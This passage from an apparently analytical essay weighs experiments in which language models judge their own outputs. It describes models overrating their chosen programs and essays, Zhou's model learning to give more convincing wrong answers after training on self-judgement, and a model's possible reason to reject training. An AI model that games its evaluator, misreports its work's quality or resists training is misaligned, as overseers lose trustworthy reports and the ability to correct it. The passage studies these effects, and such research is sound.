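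The models also had no control over the training procedure. A model that valued correct answers would have good reason to reject that training if it could predict that 1,200 updates would leave it answering "1" to everything.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the models would have caused the collapses by themselves, but it is less convincing for the 16 programs. Taking the best of a few candidates from an ordinary generator is close to the planner that the forum defender recommended, and it applies at most four bits of selection. The model still badly overrated its choice. The defender could fairly reply that the choice did no harm, since the selected programs worked as often as the others.

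The author in the essay experiment is also closer to Turner's kind of agent, because its task was to improve an essay and nothing in the process directly maximised the score. GPT-3.5 still overrated the resulting essays, although the author did see the scores.

The training results also matter for the defender's third premise, because training on self-judgement can teach a proposer to exploit its evaluator's flaws. Zhou's model still gave more convincing wrong answers to new problems after training had finished. An agent could learn such a habit in training and later act on it while pursuing some other goal.

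A direct test of Turner's view would let the model control how it uses its own judgement, which none of these experiments did. The model might choose how many candidates to compare, whether to judge them in a fresh session, and when to request an outside check. Researchers could then see whether it avoids the procedures that would mislead it.
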